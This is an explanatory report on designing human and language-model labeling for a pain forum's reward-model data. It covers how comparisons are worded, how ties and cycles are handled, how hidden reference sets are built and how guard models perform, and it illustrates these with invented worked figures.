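Raters asked "Which reply is better?" may mix all their reasons into one answer. To remove some of those reasons from the comparison, the forum can first have raters label each reply for safety and have someone check its facts. The developer then pairs only replies that pass and asks members, "Which of these would you rather see under this post?" The developer can still use the safety labels on failed replies as training data.

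Hired workers need a different question, such as "Going by the guideline and the examples, which reply would members prefer?" Their answers are predictions, so the developer should store them separately from members' own choices. A worker's prediction can also just be the worker's own opinion. In the r/ChangeMyView survey described earlier, members' guesses about moderators' decisions closely followed the members' own views.

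Some replies are good in one respect and bad in another. In the study by Ali and colleagues, 21% of the responses that raters considered emotionally aware also seemed toxic to them. If the forum cares about several qualities, it can ask for a separate choice on each, such as "Which is kinder?" and "Which is more useful?", and decide openly how much each should count. Separate choices take longer to collect, so they may be worth requesting only for a sample.

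Raters also need separate options for saying that two replies are equally good and that neither is acceptable. The basic Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for ties, so the developer must decide how to treat them. Suppose 30 of 100 members choose A, 10 choose B and 60 call it a tie. Dropping the ties gives A a 75% share and a lead of 1.10. Counting each tie as half a vote for each reply gives A 60% and a lead of 0.41. The second method is usually more faithful, since most members saw no difference. A vote that neither is acceptable should send the pair back for new drafts. In an early study, Zhang and colleagues let participants who disliked every option describe the response they wanted, and the forum could do the same.

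A short reason makes a choice much easier to interpret. Community Alignment includes written reasons for 44% of its comparisons, and auditors read samples of these reasons to find careless raters. The forum could offer a few boxes to tick, such as "tone", "accuracy", "length" and "fits the forum", and ask for a sentence of explanation on perhaps one pair in four.

### How a badly posed comparison appears in the data

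A nearly even split can mean that the replies are alike, that members really disagree, or that the question was unclear. The invented figures below show how to tell these causes apart. In each case, the forum shows members the same pair again a week later, with the replies in reverse order.

| Pair | Prefer A | Prefer B | Tie | Same answer the second time | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
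| Two similar expressions of sympathy | 14% | 16% | 70% | 75% | "No real difference" |
| A asks a question, B shares an experience | 46% | 44% | 10% | 90% | Both sides mention the question, which some welcome and others find tiring |
| A is warm with a wrong date, B is curt and correct | 45% | 45% | 10% | 55% | A's supporters mention tone, and B's mention accuracy |

A reward model would learn from all three pairs that A and B deserve about equal scores, but only the second pair shows a stable disagreement about the forum's norms. The third is badly posed. Its raters were answering different questions, and many changed their answer when they saw the pair again. Correcting the date in reply A would make the pair a useful comparison of tone.

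The forum can look for other warning signs across the whole dataset. If members choose the reply on the left 60% of the time although the software places replies at random, many are not reading carefully. If they choose the longer reply three quarters of the time regardless of content, the model may learn to write long replies. Pairing replies of similar length would show whether members prefer the content rather than the length.

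Another sign is a cycle, where a member prefers, say, A to B because it is warmer, B to C because it is more accurate, and C to A because it is shorter. No set of scores can reproduce those three choices. Someone choosing at random, with no ties, would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three responses, so a rate near that suggests guessing. If careful raters produce cycles mainly on one type of post, they are probably switching between standards, and the forum should ask about each standard separately for those posts.

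## Dividing the labeling among members, instructed workers and language models

The pain forum can use different raters for different parts of the project. Members can write the rule and label a small reference set. Outside workers can then apply the rule to most of the replies and refer those they disagree about to members, whose rulings show where the rule needs amending. Researchers have built and tested parts of this procedure separately, so a project that combines them has to check each step itself.

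### How much work returns to members

Suppose the forum has 10,000 replies to label for breaches of its rule. (All figures in this example are invented.) Members label 500 of them as the reference set. Two outside workers label each of the other 9,500 and disagree on 15%, or 1,425 replies, which go to members. Members label 1,925 replies in total.

| Task | Replies | Ratings per reply | Hours, at two minutes per rating |
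|---|---|---|---|
| Members label the reference set | 500 | 3 | 50 |
| Outside workers label the rest | 9,500 | 2 | 633 |
| Members settle disagreements | 1,425 | 3 | 143 |

Members would spend about 193 hours on this, compared with 1,000 hours if three of them rated every reply.

The saving depends on how often the workers disagree. In Alipour and colleagues' Reddit logs, about one in seven moderation actions (close to 15%) was part of a dispute. The workers hired to apply a rule against rudeness for *Venire* disagreed more, and their close votes, described earlier, imply that two workers picked at random would have disagreed on at least a fifth of the test comments. If the forum's workers disagreed on 30% of replies, members would have to label 3,350.

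### Building the reference set

Members use the reference set to write the guideline and choose its examples, and the forum later uses the set to test the workers. The same reply cannot serve both purposes, because a reply doesn't test workers who saw its answer in training. The forum could use 200 of the 500 replies for the guideline and mix the other 300, unmarked, into the workers' ordinary tasks. This adds 20 hours of outside work.

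In *Wikibench*, Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested a system that lets Wikipedia editors build a reference set together. Over about a week, 12 editors labeled 757 changes to articles as damaging or not, and as made in good or bad faith. Each editor gave an individual label and could mark it as low-confidence. Each change also had a shared label, which any editor could revise after discussion.

Recording confidence helped separate two kinds of disagreement. When editors disagreed and were unsure, the change was probably ambiguous, but when they disagreed confidently, they were more likely to hold different standards. For example, one change broke a style guideline but arguably made the article easier to read. On the pain forum, unsure members may need to see more of the conversation, while confident members who disagree need to decide what the rule should be.

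Kuo and colleagues checked the shared labels using 33 changes that an older Wikipedia dataset had labeled differently. Five other editors discussed these changes without seeing either label, and their conclusions tended to match the shared labels. The older labels also came from Wikipedia editors, but only one editor had judged each change. The result therefore supports discussion among several members over one member working alone, but it does not compare members with outsiders.

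The forum should draw its 300 hidden replies at random. Wikibench's editors mostly added changes they came across while looking for vandalism, and 61% of the shared labels were "damaging". The editors warned that the data was not a representative sample. A set like this is useful for finding hard cases, but it can't show how often workers make mistakes on ordinary ones.

Past moderation decisions can give misleading results when used in place of new labels. Wikipedia's developers had found that a new model for detecting bad changes outperformed an older one at predicting which changes editors had reversed. On the Wikibench labels, however, the older model did better, ranking a damaging change above a harmless one 84% of the time, against 79% for the new model. Editors reverse changes for many reasons besides damage, and in one case a vandal had repeatedly reversed a change that removed vandalism.

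The reference set also fails if the members who label it disagree too much. The forum should measure how often two members give the same reply the same label, and exclude the replies they disagree on when calculating the workers' error rate.

### Choosing which replies to send back

Disagreement between two workers is easy to use as a signal, but it may not identify the replies where members' time would help most. *Venire* is designed to choose better by using a language model, trained on moderators' past decisions, to predict how each moderator would judge a new comment. It then recommends some comments for review by a panel.

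*Venire* simulated this process with existing labels. One rater's label served as the first decision. If a comment went to a panel, a second rater's label was added, and a third broke any tie. The paper then measured how often the final decision matched the majority of everyone who had labeled the comment. On a large set of toxicity labels, sending about a third of comments to panels produced nearly as many matches as sending all of them. On the labels from workers applying the rudeness rule, about 60% of comments had to go to panels to get a similar result. The model had far less training data for the second test, and only one label for each training comment, but the paper did not establish which difference mattered.

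Panels helped most when the first decision differed from the majority decision the model predicted. Sending panels the comments with the most predicted disagreement barely improved consistency, because a panel is little better than one person when opinion is almost evenly divided. If 55% of raters would call a comment a breach, one rater matches the majority 55% of the time and a panel of three 57%. If 80% would call it a breach, the panel raises the figure from 80% to 90%.

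Many of the 1,425 replies that divide the workers will also divide the members, so a three-member ruling will depend heavily on which members the forum asks. The forum can measure this by giving 100 settled replies to three different members. If the new panel often reverses the old one's rulings, the forum should store those replies as divided rather than treat the rulings as corrections.

A model trained on members' labels could make the choice in the way that worked best in *Venire*, by flagging any reply where the workers' label differs from the predicted view of most members. This could catch mistakes even when both workers agree. The forum would have few labels to train the model on at first, so it should check the model's predictions on the hidden replies before relying on the model.

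Members may also decide that some disputes are not worth settling. A moderator of a pregnancy support forum told the researchers that building consensus is "not always worth the bang for the buck". Other moderators worried about the extra work and about delays in deciding on live posts. Delay matters less for training data, but the workload still matters, so the forum could send back only a sample of disputes from each common type of reply.

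### Mistakes that workers share

The procedure misses a mistake if both workers make it. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,500 replies mention a habit that helps many people, such as keeping a sleep diary. Most members accept these replies, but each worker has an independent 90% chance of reading the rule literally and marking them as breaches.

| The two workers' labels | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both "breach" | 810 | The wrong label stays |
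| One "breach", one "acceptable" | 180 | Members decide |
| Both "acceptable" | 10 | The right label stays |

Workers agree on 8,075 labels, but 810 of these, about a tenth, are wrong and never reach members. Workers agree on 82% of replies like these and 85% of all replies, so their agreement rate can't be used to detect the errors. Adding a third worker would help little, since all three would still agree on the wrong label for 729 of the 810.

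The 300 hidden reference replies expose the mistake. If they have the same mix as the rest, the workers will agree with each other on about 255 of them, and about 26 of those labels will contradict the members' majority. Nearly all 26 will concern helpful habits, which makes the cause easy to find.

Rarer mistakes are harder to detect. If a shared misreading affects 1% of the labels on which workers agree, or about 80 replies, the hidden set will contain only two or three examples on average and may well contain none. The forum could ask members to check more replies, either at random or from the types where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those that mention medication.

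The replies that members do see also give some evidence of the workers' mistake. Members will find most of the 180 disputed replies about habits acceptable, and a run of similar rulings suggests that the workers are misreading the rule. The forum will notice this only if it groups rulings by type of reply. The evidence also weakens as workers make the mistake more consistently, because they disagree less often. If each worker had a 99% chance of misreading these replies, only about 20 of the 1,000 would return to members.

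### Amending the rule

Disputes led Wikibench's editors to rewrite their label definitions. Two editors gave opposite labels to a change that added more links to an article already full of them. Others joined the discussion, which moved from that change to what "damaging" meant in general. Originally, the label was defined only as indicating whether a change damaged the article. Under the new definition, editors were to compare the article before and after the change, ignore what else someone could have improved, and choose "not damaging" if the article was neither better nor worse.

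The pain forum will benefit more from such amendments if it labels the replies in batches. With five equal batches, the first would contain roughly 200 replies about helpful habits. Workers would wrongly agree on 162 of them, and members would see 36. If members then amended the guideline and the amendment worked, the forum would have 162 labels to correct instead of 810. It could search the first batch for replies about habits, then have workers label those again.

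Amendments can also cause new mistakes. If the guideline now permits "habits that help many people", a worker might accept a reply saying that many people feel better after halving their evening dose. The forum should test each amendment on replies that members have already labeled but workers have not seen, including some that resemble the permitted kind but break the rule. It should also record the guideline version with every label so that it can tell a careless worker from one who correctly applied an older version.

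A few influential members may end up writing the amendments. One Wikibench participant worried that less established editors would follow the "big guys", since everyone could see who had given each label. In the Reddit logs, moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had served on average 51 days longer than that colleague. Alipour and colleagues take this as a sign that experienced moderators correct beginners, but it could also mean that beginners are reluctant to overrule their seniors. The forum can collect rulings privately before discussion and check whether the final wording follows the majority or the most senior members.

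### Choosing whose predicted judgment counts

Before a model can predict what members think, someone has to decide which members count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes that choice explicit. Its model learns to predict how each person in a dataset would label a new comment. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 such juries from the people in the dataset, predicts their votes and reports the median result.

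In the earlier sleep diary example, 1 of 6 moderators, 6 of 15 frequent posters and 11 of 15 readers found the reply unacceptable. A jury of 12 with four people from each group would cast an average of 5.2 votes against it, so the reply would usually pass. A jury with eight readers, two posters and two moderators would average 7 votes against it. The same members' opinions can therefore lead to either label, depending on the jury's makeup.

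Gordon and colleagues trained their system on toxicity ratings from 17,280 people, on a scale from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard model that made one prediction per comment was off by 0.90, and a version given only raters' demographic groups was off by 0.81. As in the studies of demographic prediction described earlier, information about the individual helped much more than information about the group.

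The researchers also asked moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform. The sixteen usable juries changed an average of 13.6% of the standard model's decisions, mostly on comments that the original raters had disagreed about. But nobody asked members of the moderators' communities whether the new decisions were better, and the people whose votes the system predicted were general raters, not members of those communities.

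A forum could use this method only if enough of its own members had labeled replies and it had stored each person's labels separately. It would also have to publish the makeup of its jury. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer could leave out a relevant group, or blame the jury for decisions that are the developer's responsibility.

### Language models that apply a supplied rule

Like an instructed worker, a language model given the forum's guideline applies it as an outsider. It can read all 10,000 replies quickly without becoming tired or distressed, but it can misread the guideline, as workers do.

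In *Shieldstral* (2026), the developer gives the model a yes-or-no question and the text to judge, and the label comes from comparing the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". The forum could reuse the question it wrote for its workers and include the guideline. It could then send replies with a probability near 50% to members, provided that the model is wrong more often on those replies.

The forum does have to supply its rule. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models, which check text or AI systems' actions for violations. On DynaBench, a test of rules written for particular applications, two models built around a fixed list of harms caught only about 2% of violations. DynaGuard-8B, which takes the rules as input, caught 69% and classified 80% of all cases correctly.

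Models that scored well on one set of rules did not always score well on another. DynaGuard-8B judged only 64% of cases correctly on a new test by Feng and colleagues, which covers AI agents that use tools and includes policies of up to 100 rules. The team's own 4-billion-parameter model scored 89% on that test but 72% on DynaBench. About half the cases in each test were violations, so guessing would score about 50%. These are small models, and larger ones may do better. The tests also measure agreement with their creators' answers, not with the judgments of a community that lives under the rules.

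The evidence from real communities is less encouraging. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) tested models on moderation decisions from 97 Reddit forums. ChatGPT did no better with a forum's written rules than with only the forum's name. The study concludes that moderators' actual criteria often cannot be inferred from the official rules. A model's training data may also include information about a large forum, which would make the name alone informative. The data is less likely to cover a small pain forum, so the longer guideline and members' examples matter more there.

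### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to decide whether a model can replace a human rater. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement (alpha) before and after the replacement. It repeats this many times on resampled items. The model passes if, with 95% confidence, the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough.

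The researchers tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With each model's best prompt, 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. The outcome depended heavily on the dataset, so a model that passes on restaurant reviews may fail on safety.

Four models passed on the DICES-350 conversations when the test drew human labels from the whole pool: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and much smaller Gemma-3-12B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. When the test was repeated within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latine raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

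All of these failures were narrow, and running 13 tests on each model made a failure by chance more likely. But all three models failed on the same group, Latine raters. In the shuffling test by Prabhakaran and colleagues, this was also the only ethnic group whose distinct pattern of agreement could not be explained by chance. The failures may therefore reflect a real difference that the pooled test averaged away.

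Passing on DICES is also fairly easy. Human raters' alpha was 0.20, which makes their disagreement 0.80. The test allows a 10% increase in disagreement, to 0.88, so the mixed panel could pass with an alpha as low as 0.12. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test where human agreement is below 0.2, because a model that labels at random can pass when agreement is very low.

The test also cannot detect mistakes that a model shares with the human raters. If the forum ran it on the outside workers' labels, a model that interpreted "advice" literally could pass by agreeing with them. The forum should run it on the 300 hidden reference replies, each of which has labels from three members. If readers and posters have different norms, the forum should also run the test within each group, which requires at least three people from each group to label every reply.

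### Asking a model to predict members' views

The forum can also ask a model to estimate what share of members would object to a reply, rather than to apply the rule. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on this kind of question. The study used 120 online comments that at least 50 members of a target group had rated for toxicity. Other people and several language models estimated what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic.

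People predicted their own gender's judgments better than the other gender's. The error was especially large when women predicted men's judgments, and the difference was smaller when men predicted women's. The error of GPT-OSS 120B, the model in this comparison, varied less across the groups. For women's judgments, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average rating of three to five women.

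But three to five ratings give only a rough answer. If a comment divides a group evenly, the average of five yes-or-no ratings typically misses the true share by about 22 percentage points. A larger panel of members would soon do better. Asking the same model again would not help much, because its answers vary little and tend to repeat the same error. Given the trade-off between bias and chance described earlier, only reducing the model's bias would make a large difference.

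A small forum's judgments may also be harder for a model to predict than those of women or men in general. On DICES, the model's error grew as the target group became more specific, and was generally larger for less common groups. People outperformed most models at predicting which comments men and nonbinary people would judge differently. Amin and colleagues conclude that human raters remain essential for narrow or rare groups.

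The wording of a question affects how a model answers it. Letting models reason at length before answering sometimes made their predictions worse. The reasoning tended to shift from estimating how many people would object to deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. The forum wants the second kind of judgment when it asks whether a reply breaks the rule, but not when it asks for a prediction of members' views. It should therefore ask the two questions separately, keep the answers apart and test each against members' labels.

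In the mixed procedure, a model may be most useful for checking the replies on which workers agree. Suppose a model gives 60% of the 810 mislabeled replies about habits the label members would give. It would flag those 486 replies for review. If its labels also differed from the workers' on 5% of the other 7,265 replies on which workers agreed, and the workers were right, it would add 363 false alarms. Members would have 849 more replies to judge, and 324 mistakes would remain. If the model instead labeled replies by their literal meaning, as the workers did, and matched members on only 5% of the mislabeled replies, it would flag about 40 of them and still raise 363 false alarms. The forum can use the hidden reference replies to find out which kind of model it has before members review any flags.
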